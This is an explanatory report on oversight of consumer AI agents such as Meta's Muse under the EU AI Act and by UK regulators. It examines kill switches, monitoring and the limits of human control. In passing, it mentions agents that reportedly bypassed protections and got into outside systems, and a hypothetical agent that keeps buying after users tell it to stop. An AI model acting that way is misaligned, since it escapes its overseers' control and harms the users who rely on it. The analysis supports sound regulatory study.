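# Model providers and platforms as overseers of consumer AI agents

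## Who is left to oversee an agent when its user is a private person

A consumer AI agent is software that acts for a private person outside work, for example by sending mail, filling in forms or buying things. Overseeing it means watching it, judging what it does, stepping in when it goes wrong and repairing the damage. A hospital or bank that uses an AI system has staff who can do this, and a regulator can hold the organisation to it. A household has no such staff, which leaves the person who gave the instruction and the companies that supplied the agent, trained the AI model inside it, or run the phone, browser or app store through which the person got it.

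Meta's Muse is one example. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) describes an agent that sends email, books travel, pays through a digital wallet and keeps working after the user closes the app. According to The Week's *Muse*, Meta launched it in the United States and Canada in September 2026 and in the United Kingdom that November, by which time people in the first two countries had downloaded it 11 million times.

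Suppose a parent connects Muse to her email and asks it to book flights for the school holiday. Muse finds the dates in a message from the school, compares fares, fills in the airline's forms and shows her the total. She approves, and Muse pays. But the message was from last year, so the family has non-refundable tickets for the wrong week.

### The four parts of oversight

Users need to see what an agent does before they can oversee it. Muse keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do next, and the user can watch it browse and take over, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). But a record is of limited help because agents run steps together, which the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, calls "bundling". An agent might pull personal data from several sources, compare products, accept terms, start a payment and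 pass details to a courier. The user never experiences each step as a separate decision, according to the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The parent's trouble began when the agent chose one email over another without asking her.

Judging an agent's action means comparing it with what the user wanted. Meta runs a separate security agent that checks Muse's actions, and the information it sends out, against the permissions the user has granted. The flights would have passed that check as Meta describes it, since she had given Muse access to her mailbox and approved the purchase. Checking the date on the school's email would have caught the mistake, but that is a check on the agent's reasoning, and Meta describes a check on its permissions. Some errors are even harder to catch by reviewing one action at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how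 Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees liked, but by the end of the month the business had lost money, partly because Claude kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost, though each sale would have looked ordinary on its own.

A user can most easily stop Meta's Muse when it asks for her approval, which it does before every purchase. She can let it take other steps without asking, and "low-risk" tasks can go ahead with no sign-off at all, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. She has less power to stop Muse during those steps, especially if it is working while she is asleep. She can also halt only her own Muse, whereas Meta, which gives each Muse its own virtual computer in the cloud, could halt all of them.

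Correcting a mistake afterwards means repairing the harm, for example by seeking a refund from the airline or apologising for an email, and preventing it from happening again. The parent can edit what Muse remembers or reset it, but she cannot change how the model weighs an old email against a new one. Shortly before the UK launch, Reuters reported on faults that Meta's own employees had encountered, including a message from Muse that contained random bank balances. According to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026), most of the reported faults apparently came from a bug that has since been fixed. Users probably could not have fixed it by changing a setting.

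### Why a household has no deployer

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most useful terms for describing each party's role. Muse's first three markets are outside the EU, but the Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

Article 3 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the Commission's preliminary view that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and will count as an AI system because it has some form of interface. An agent can therefore have two kinds of provider, a model provider that supplies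 the model and an agent provider that supplies the finished agent to consumers, though one company may be both. The Act has no category for host platforms, which are the operating systems, browsers and app stores on which agents run or through which they reach people. An app store might fit the Act's definition of a distributor, a party in the supply chain that makes a system available on the market, but a phone's operating system fits that definition less well.

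The same article defines a deployer as whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, the European Commission interprets "authority" as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. If the parent lived in Dublin, where the Act applies, she would plainly meet this test, because she chose the agent, connected it and told it what to buy. She would be a deployer if she had booked the same flights for her own business, but the definition excludes her because she booked them for her family. Article 2(10) separately exempts people whose use is purely personal from deployers' obligations. The duty of human oversight that the Act places on deployers of high-risk systems would therefore apply to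 nobody in her household.

Whether use is personal or professional depends on the activity, so one person can switch between the two in an afternoon. The Commission treats an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it. Meta suggests that Muse can help sell a car for more. Selling the family car once is presumably personal use, while trading cars every weekend would be professional, even though the agent, its permissions and the screen are the same.

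An agent stays within the scope of the AI Act even when its private user is exempt from a deployer's duties. The Commission gives the example of an emotion recognition system meant for private use, perhaps by an autistic person. The user has no deployer's duties, but the system remains high-risk and its provider must comply in full. Recital 13 of the Act adds that the use of a system may affect people other than its deployer, which for an agent that reads mail means everyone who writes to the household. Still, several of the Act's definitions are written as if every system had a deployer. Instructions for use exist to inform "the deployer", and a recall concerns systems made available "to deployers". Whoever supervises an agent in a home without a deployer can be called the residual overseer, and who that is depends a good deal on how the agent reached the home.

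### Three arrangements

In the single-company arrangement, one firm makes both the model and the agent. In the rented-model arrangement, an agent provider builds on another company's model. In the self-run arrangement, the user installs an open-source agent on her own machine. The table shows what each party can physically do, regardless of what the law requires.

| Party | Single company | Rented model | Self-run agent |
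|---|---|---|---|
| User | Sees what the company displays; judges results; stops and resets her own agent | The same, within what the agent provider displays | All four parts, if she has the skill and the time |
| Agent provider | All four parts, for every user at once | Sees and judges actions; stops the service; corrects everything except the model | Publishes code and fixes; cannot see or stop installed copies |
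| Model provider | The same company | Sees traffic to the model; can judge patterns in it; stops by cutting off access; corrects the model | With a hosted model, as under "Rented model"; with a downloaded model, none of the four |
| Host platform | Controls distribution and access to the device; sees little of work done in the cloud | The same, and more if the agent runs on the device or in the browser | Can restrict what the program touches; often has no store listing to remove |

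Meta makes both Muse and the model it runs on, Muse Spark, so it can log and screen the agent's actions, shut it down and retrain the model. Meta is weakest at judging those actions, because it has a great deal of evidence about what the agent did and much less about what the family meant. Apple and Google distribute the app, and either could drop it from its store or limit what it reads on the phone. But Muse does its work on a remote computer, and people can also reach it through WhatsApp, so removing the app would mostly keep out new app users and leave existing agents running.

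If a small travel company had built the agent on a rented model, the company and the model provider would each see only part of what happened. The travel company would see bookings and complaints. The model provider would see a stream of requests, some containing the school's email, and might notice an account that looks like fraud, but it could hardly tell whether this customer had agreed to this flight. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the dependence as mutual. Agent providers need information from model providers about how the model behaves and where it fails, and model providers cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. Some faults, for instance a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every agent. However, if the model provider cuts off the travel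 company, it also cuts off every household the company serves, perhaps halfway through a booking.

The DRCF suggests a way to divide responsibility in such chains. Model providers may build the basic tools for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, system providers may adapt them to the risks of their setting, and deployers may handle oversight and reporting while the system runs. This division makes sense for a firm, but a household has no deployer to do the daily monitoring. Either the parent does it, unpaid and untrained, or the travel company takes it on.

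With a self-run agent, oversight falls mainly to the user. One example is OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Engadget names as the less accessible alternative to Muse. Its user can read the logs, edit the code and shut the agent down, and the people who wrote it cannot reach her copy. If the agent sends its requests to a commercial model over the internet, that model's provider still sees them and can close the account. If she has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, no model provider oversees the agent.

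The legal roles also become unclear here. *Mind The Gap* (2026) considers someone who wraps an open-weight model in an execution loop (software that keeps calling the model until a task is done) and connects it to a live database. Doing so fundamentally changes what the system can do and removes the separation between provider and deployer. Read literally, the Act might even make a hobbyist who assembles an agent at home its provider. A provider can be a natural person who develops a system and puts it into service under her own name, "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, and the personal-use exclusion removes only deployers' obligations. The drafters can hardly have meant this, and "under its own name or trademark" fits a home project poorly, but the definitions alone do not rule it out. The people who publish the open-source agent mostly fall outside the Act, which exempts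 systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or trigger the transparency rules.

### Having the power and having the duty

Whoever controls the machines or accounts an agent runs on has the power to intervene, for example by switching off the server. The duty to intervene comes from law, and a person or company can have one without the other.

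Providers often have the power to oversee their agents but no duty to do so. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in November 2026 that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for Muse. Meta could already monitor Muse before it made this commitment. Companies do have commercial reasons to supervise their agents, since customers leave products that lose their money. Those reasons may weaken where a stranger bears the harm, or where intervening would lose a sale. The Week reports that Meta's long-term plan is to take a small fee on everything people buy through Muse. Under that plan, Meta would earn the same fee on tickets for the wrong week as on tickets for the right one.

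A duty to oversee an agent does little good if whoever holds it lacks the power to carry it out. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the American experience of software suppliers pushing risk management onto end users, which can undermine it when the people responsible lack practical control. The same objection would apply to a law that required the developers of an open-source agent to stop copies they cannot reach.

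The Commission's guidelines suggest one way to tie the two together, though only for practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as harmful manipulation. They assign responsibility for each measure to whoever in the chain is best placed to take it. They also expect a provider to act once it becomes aware of misuse, which may happen when the system runs on a platform it controls and it performs checks. This creates a perverse incentive not to check, since a provider that doesn't may never learn of misuse and so may not be expected to act. The guidelines do not solve this problem by asking for constant monitoring, because under them monitoring for misuse should not amount to general monitoring of what deployers do.

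The AI Act is also only one source of duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) lists the others that agent providers face at the same time, including data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act, the Digital Services Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. The four UK regulators in the DRCF agree that agents do not fall outside the UK's existing regimes. The law therefore still applies to a household without a deployer, but these regimes cover personal data, security, unfair terms or defects, and none of them starts from the question of who should have been overseeing the agent.

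Cases differ in who can see what the agent does, who can stop it, who is obliged to, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. In the case of the family with the wrong tickets, the parent and Meta could both see the booking. She could have stopped it at the approval screen, and Meta's systems, which had handled the old email, could have stopped it earlier with a better check. It is much less clear whether anyone was obliged to stop it, and who pays for the tickets depends on contract, consumer and product liability law, which differs between countries. If she had run the agent on her own laptop with a downloaded model, only she could have seen or stopped the booking, nobody would clearly have been obliged to stop it, and she would very probably have borne the loss.

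## What the EU AI Act asks of providers when there is no deployer

If Meta brought Muse to Ireland and the family with the wrong tickets lived in Dublin, no one in the family would be a deployer, so any duty under the AI Act would fall on Meta. But the Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and an agent that books flights and answers mail is not ordinarily one.

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers (such as a medical device), or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, recruitment and law enforcement, but does not list travel, shopping or household mail. The Act also has lighter transparency rules for chatbots and generated content. According to a general FAQ from the European Commission, all other systems carry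 no obligations. An estimate from the time of the Act's proposal put these at 85% of AI systems.

The table runs the flight-booking agent through the articles that matter most.

| Article | What it requires | Who must do it | The agent that books the family's flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, prohibited practices | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people, among other bans | Providers and deployers | Applies to the provider |
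| 14, human oversight | Build the system so that people can effectively oversee it in use | Provider of a high-risk system | Does not apply |
| 20, corrective action | Fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the requirements | Provider of a high-risk system | Does not apply |
| 26, deployer duties | Put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes dangerous | Deployer of a high-risk system | Does not apply |
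| 50, transparency | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | Mostly providers, partly deployers | The provider's part applies |
| 53, all general-purpose models | Document the model, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright | Model provider | Applies to the model |
| 55, models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Model provider | Applies if the model meets the threshold |
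| 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and review evidence of how the system behaves after release | Provider of a high-risk system | Does not apply |

### The duties that fall away

Articles 14, 20 and 72 cover much of what a household would want from its supplier. If Muse were a high-risk system, they would require Meta to let people oversee it, to monitor how it behaved in their homes and to correct it when it fell short. Monitoring might well have revealed a pattern of agents acting on last year's emails. The Act's definition of post-market monitoring is broad enough to include this. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, the definition covers all activities by which providers learn from the use of their AI systems, whatever the risk class. But Article 72 requires monitoring only for high-risk systems.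 Meta may look for such faults, though the Act does not oblige it to.

This gap would exist even if there were a deployer. If the parent were a consultant booking a work trip, she would be a deployer, and still neither she nor Meta would owe any of the four duties. Her status matters only when the system is high-risk, because Article 26 then applies to her if she is using it for work, but to nobody if her use is personal.

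Even providers of high-risk systems have some time before these duties begin. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up the bodies that check compliance. An agent already on sale when the duties start may be exempt until its provider modifies it significantly, if the rule the Commission describes in its FAQ carries over to the new dates. Providers change their agents so often that this exemption might not last long.

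### What every agent provider still owes

The bans in Article 5 apply to all AI systems, whatever their risk class. Two of them matter for agents. One bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and the other bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission says complying may require agent providers to build in safeguards during design and development.

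Neither ban covers mistakes such as acting on an old email. An agent that invented a "last seat" warning to push the parent towards a more expensive fare would be deceiving her, though a loss of a few hundred euros may not count as significant harm. The case for applying a ban would be stronger if an agent steered a man with dementia into the same purchase week after week.

From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and this ban includes a duty that continues after release. A provider breaks the ban if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent that and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add that a provider that retains effective control, for instance through a web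 interface, could be expected to follow up cases of misuse. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, including whether it is open source. The EU can therefore write a supervisory duty that needs no deployer and grows with the provider's control, but it has done so for one kind of harm, which is far more serious than a wasted air fare.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of interactive AI systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. The parent already knows that Muse is an AI, but the people it writes to may not. It is less clear whether a school secretary who receives one of its emails counts as interacting with it, since the Commission's summary of the rule refers to telling "users". The marks might help her more than the notice. Anthropic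 plans to offer a tool that detects its watermark, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), although readers will see no difference in the text. The duty to disclose deepfakes falls on deployers, so it does not apply to a private user.

None of this requires anyone to monitor what an agent does. A provider could comply fully with Article 50 even if its agent booked the wrong week for every user.

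### What the model provider owes

The Act regulates the model inside an agent in a separate chapter, as Nannini, Maran and colleagues point out. Article 53 requires the provider of every general-purpose model to document it, give certain information to authorities and to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This benefits an agent provider that rents the model, but it benefits the household only indirectly.

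Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which only the largest developers use, and the Commission can designate other models. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation, so the qualities that make a model good at running an agent also make these duties more likely to apply.

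The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows it gains a presumption that it complies with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, requires providers to test a model inside larger systems, with tools attached, as well as on single questions. It also has several requirements that continue after release:

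- **Monitoring.** The provider keeps collecting evidence, including user feedback and incident reports, and uses it to decide whether the model can stay in use.
- **Mitigation.** If a risk has become unacceptable, or foreseeably will, the provider must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again.
- **Incidents.** The provider investigates a serious incident, reports on it to the AI Office (the Commission's body for supervising these models) and proposes what the regulator should do.

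The Code is less demanding about the safeguards themselves. For example, it mentions tools for identifying agents and monitoring incidents involving them, but leaves each provider to judge whether the tools are suitable and necessary.

Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign. Article 55 would still bind Meta if it supplied Muse Spark in the EU and the model met the threshold. As a non-signatory, Meta should then report to the AI Office on how it intends to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

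### Whether a wrong payment is a systemic risk

These requirements all concern systemic risks. The Code names four that every provider of such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Under the Act, any other risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities" (those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models), has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the supply chain.

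A wrong payment may not meet the first criterion, that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities. Weak models misread dates more often than strong ones, so this sort of error is not specific to advanced capabilities and probably becomes rarer as models improve. The criterion would exclude very little if it covered every risk that arises because people trust good models with more tasks. This weakens the argument that the exposure is a product of capability because people only trust a very capable model with their bank card.

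The scale test is easier to meet. One family's lost fare has no effect on the EU market, but suppose an update made every copy of an agent pay certain invoices twice. If the agent had 11 million users, matching Muse's early downloads, and each lost €50, they would lose €550 million in total within a few days. That could plausibly count as a significant impact, and it would certainly have spread at scale. The provider could still argue that much simpler payment software might have had the same bug.

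Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same objection about discrimination. Biased output can come from models well behind the frontier, so it may never count as a systemic risk, even though it would be best fixed in the model. They think the Act confuses which risks are systemic with which models should face the strictest rules. The same confusion affects how the Act treats consumer losses. An agent that kept buying after its users told it to stop would get more attention, because the Code treats a capability to evade human oversight as a source of systemic risk.

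The bar for reporting a serious incident is different because the definition does not require an effect on the EU market. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The loss from non-refundable tickets does not qualify. An emptied savings account might qualify if money counts as property, which the definition does not specify. The model provider must report an incident only if it has a causal link to the provider's model, which can be hard to establish with agents. For example, the school's old email, the model's reading of it and the design of the approval screen all contributed to the family's loss.

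The parent would do better to look to the consumer and liability law that the Act leaves unchanged, and perhaps eventually to the Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer law still being developed.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office it can demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective or risk-reducing measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 93 also lets it restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw or recall the model.

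Withdrawing a model would stop every agent that runs on it, including agents whose providers had done nothing wrong. The Commission seems very unlikely to do this over misbooked flights. It also has no duty to act after a serious incident. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act expressly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents with high-risk systems, by a recall if necessary, but lets the Commission decide whether to intervene against a model.

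Who supervises the agent itself depends on who made the model. The European Commission's *Article 75*, its online text of the amended provision, makes the AI Office the sole supervisor when one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the agent, with a few exceptions such as AI in regulated products. The AI Office also supervises any AI system built into a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. Muse would therefore fall to the AI Office, whereas an agent that a small travel company built on a rented model would fall to a national authority. If that authority could not get the information about the model that it needed to finish investigating a high-risk agent, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply what it considered relevant.

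A new Article 75a gives the AI Office powers over the agents it supervises (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*). It can open an investigation on reasonable suspicion, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, and require the company to keep relevant data. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also recover the cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules. Under market surveillance law, it can have other companies restrict access to the interfaces through which people reach an AI system, which is one of the few powers that might affect a host platform.

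These powers exist to enforce the Act's obligations, and few of them apply to an ordinary household agent. The AI Office could inspect Meta's offices over a missing AI notice or a manipulative sales technique. It could also investigate whether Meta had wrongly treated Muse as outside the high-risk class. But a careless booking breaks no rule in the Act, so the AI Office would have nothing to order Meta to correct. The AI Office's Complaint Tool lets anyone report an infringement by a provider it supervises, but the parent would have no infringement to report for her loss. The Act also gives her no right to sue.

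*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names no company or agent under investigation, but it says the rules for advanced models address the risk of AI acting outside human control. The Commission's specific work on agents looks more like preparation, including a call for tenders with a part on evaluating agents' safety and security. The number of cases it brings will also depend on staff. Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Office is probably understaffed and cannot match AI companies' pay, and people who know how to evaluate agents are even scarcer.

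### Ranking applicants for a nanny's job

The same agent can come much closer to the high-risk rules if the parent uses it to help hire a nanny. Suppose twelve people reply to her ad by email, and she tells the agent to rank them and draft polite rejections for the bottom nine. The agent ranks one woman eleventh because of a three-year gap in her work history, which she spent raising her own child, and the parent never opens her application.

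Annex III lists systems intended for recruitment or selection, and Nannini and colleagues treat an agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates as plainly high-risk. The entry does not restrict this category to companies. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and scoring applicants on their work history is almost certainly profiling.

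A system's intended purpose is whatever its provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising, so the parent's request does not determine it. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. Excluding them only in the terms of service is not enough if other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Muse would probably be high-risk if Meta advertised it for hiring a babysitter or as an assistant for anything, but probably not if Meta consistently ruled out recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite an expert study of 106 AI uses in which nearly 40% could not be placed conclusively in a risk class.

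If the agent is high-risk, then from December 2027 Meta must design it for human oversight, monitor it after release and correct its failures. If the ranking breaches discrimination law, Meta might also have to report it to the AI Office as a serious incident, because the definition covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. These duties help the applicant, but hiring a nanny for one's own children is most likely a personal activity, even though it makes the parent an employer, so there is still no deployer. Nobody has to put a competent person in charge of the ranking, and nobody owes the applicant the explanation that a nanny agency using the same agent would owe her if the ranking played a part in a decision that significantly affected her.

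Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. If Meta has excluded recruitment and the parent asks the agent for help with it anyway, the better view is that her one request does not change the purpose Meta specified. Neither she nor Meta would then owe the applicant anything under the high-risk rules. On a literal reading, however, her request could make her a provider, like a hobbyist who assembles an agent at home.

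Providers will therefore be tempted to formally exclude recruitment but let the agent do it when asked. The draft guidelines discourage this, since a disclaimer does not count if the provider's other materials contradict it. Meta could make its exclusion credible by having Muse decline to rank job applicants, a change it can apply to every user at once.

### Why Article 14 fits agents badly

If Muse counts as high-risk, Article 14 applies. The article requires a provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee it understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A stop button, or something similar, must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

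Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this assumes a kind of control that people rarely have over agents. An overseer would have to follow the agent's behaviour in real time, but agents can act faster than people can read and may start further agents of their own. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody can specify in advance the events that should trigger it, and agents are useful largely because they can handle situations nobody specified. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there is none for a sent email or a non-refundable ticket. Close oversight also reduces the benefit of using an agent.

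They also find gaps between the duties of the different parties. The provider of a high-risk system must design it for oversight and either build in the measures or specify them for the deployer, but the deployer has no clear duty to carry out the specified measures. The agent provider must help users interpret the output and detect failures, which takes detailed knowledge of the model, but the Act does not require the model provider to disclose that much. The Code does not fill the gap either, since it recognises loss of control as a risk but includes no oversight protocols and no model-level emergency stop. Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts over time in ways its provider cannot trace is currently unable to meet the Act's requirements.

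The Commission says the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents, though the AI Office will consider further strategies if necessary. Gardhouse and colleagues do not dispute that the Act covers most agents, but they criticize what the rules achieve once they apply. The Commission's short statement does not address that criticism.

Part of the critique is weaker for an agent like Muse than for agents in general. Muse asks before every purchase, so it stops in a safe state before any money moves, and Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". The objection about reversal still holds for emails and for small tasks that Muse completes without asking.

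A firm must at least put somebody competent in charge of overseeing an agent, but a household has no such duty. The provider of a household agent might claim to have satisfied Article 14 with an activity log, a stop button and a page of advice, though nobody would be obliged to read the log. Article 14, however, lets the provider either build oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer to implement, and without a deployer nobody can implement those measures. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the provider must then build in all the oversight itself, for example by having the agent compare the date on a school's email with today's before it offers to book. The Commission has not adopted that reading in its published view on agents, and the reading would help only users of agents that count as high-risk.

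## Meta's Muse in the UK: how four regulators dealt with a consumer agent

The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the AI Act, so the four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) applied the laws they already enforced to Muse. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. By launch day Meta had rewritten part of its contract with users, agreed to report to the ICO and left some functions out of the UK version.

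### From the US launch to the UK launch

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to The News International's *Mark Zuckerberg brings AI-powered shopping to UK with Muse* (2026). In October the ICO said it had asked Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. Some of these agents had reportedly bypassed protections and got into outside systems.

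On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), they welcomed agents that buy things and deal with businesses for their users, but warned of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They wanted businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. They also wanted businesses to consider how to disclose any commercial interest behind an agent's recommendations, which would matter for Meta if it goes ahead with its reported plan to take a fee on purchases through Muse.

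On 16 November the regulators wrote to four ministers, including the Chancellor (DRCF, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the regulators expect firms to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later product changes against the same requirements. They also want early contact from companies, such as banks and phone companies, that are considering deals with agent providers. A letter to ministers places no obligation on any company, but Meta was already in talks with the CMA and almost certainly knew about it.

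Meta released Muse in the UK eight days later, on 24 November. The CMA, the ICO and the FCA each published a statement the same day.

### What the UK version does

Meta suggests that British users ask Muse to chase a refund, renew their car insurance or keep track of the school calendar. At the online grocers Ocado and Sainsbury's, it can fill a basket, choose a delivery slot and place the order. Only adults may use it. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that gives agents a separate digital version of the user's card, or through Shop Pay in stores that support it.

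The user decides how much access Muse gets to each service, so she can let it read her email without letting it send any. She can also let it carry out tasks other than purchases without asking each time, and she chooses how long that permission lasts. Meta says Muse shows the user an email and waits for her approval before sending it, but Meta names only purchases as needing approval every time, so she may be able to give standing permission to send emails too.

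The UK version of Muse, unlike the US version, cannot see a user's bank balances, investments or mortgage information, and it offers no personalised financial guidance, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said the company wants to connect Muse to UK banks, but only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. Muse may still see a good deal of financial information, since a connected mailbox can easily contain card statements and letters about a loan.

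### What the regulators obtained

The CMA obtained changes to Meta's terms without issuing an order. According to the CMA (2026), Meta told it about the planned launch several weeks beforehand, and the two discussed how the terms should reflect consumers' statutory rights. Meta then made the terms fairer, though the CMA does not say which clauses changed. Meta chose to cooperate, but the law required its terms to be fair and prohibited it from misleading consumers. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected.

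The ICO obtained the monitoring and reporting scheme to scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops, according to its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The ICO does not say what Meta will measure, how often it will report or how long the scheme will last. The scheme is voluntary, so Meta could presumably leave it without breaking the law, but would still be responsible for Muse's compliance with data protection law. The scheme resembles the AI Act's post-market monitoring, but it covers how Muse handles personal data, so a misread date might never come up unless users complain.

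The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) explains when an agent needs authorisation, without naming any company. An agent that only gives information may not need it. According to Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026), a company whose agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions must work out which of those activities require the FCA's permission. The FCA looks at what the agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice as activities that may need authorisation.

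An agent can also start to need authorisation after launch. Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending and later starts recommending credit products, which may make its provider a credit broker. It is unclear whether Muse needs authorisation. Renewing car insurance might count as arranging a financial product, probably depending on whether Muse picks the policy or only fills in the form for one the user has picked. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs in October that tools giving general information are currently entirely outside regulation and that the boundary may eventually have to move, but he did not ask for new powers.

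Ofcom's role is the least settled. The law firm Ashurst points out that an agent could count as a search service under online safety law if it gathers information from several websites and presents it to the user. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content such as fraud.

The table separates the rules that bind Meta from the steps it agreed to take.

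| Rule or step | Status | If Meta fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Fair terms and no misleading claims | Binding under consumer law | The CMA could seek a fine and compensation |
| The amended terms | Agreed after talks; now part of Meta's contract with users | Users could rely on the terms, and the CMA could reopen the matter |
| Lawful use of personal data | Binding under data protection law | The ICO could take enforcement action |
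| Monitoring and reporting to the ICO | Voluntary | No penalty for leaving the scheme |
| FCA authorisation | Binding if the agent carries out a regulated activity | The FCA could intervene |
| No connection to UK banks | Meta's decision, though connecting may require a licence | Depends on what the connection does |
| Early contact with regulators and checks before launch | The regulators' expectation | No penalty for missing the step itself |

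### Whether existing law makes the supplier responsible

In their joint statement, the four regulators wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". That wording fits a shop that uses an agent to serve its customers better than it fits Muse, which Meta supplies and a parent sets to work.

In March 2026 the CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for shops of this kind and other businesses that use agents to answer queries, process refunds or recommend products. A business is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The example in the guidance closest to Muse is a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deal.

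In its statement on Muse, the CMA applied similar reasoning to the companies that supply personal agents. These companies will always know far more than their customers about how the product works and where it fails, so they must understand the risks and act on them, including after launch. This is a good argument for making suppliers responsible, but the rules behind it mostly concern what suppliers tell their customers and put in customer contracts.

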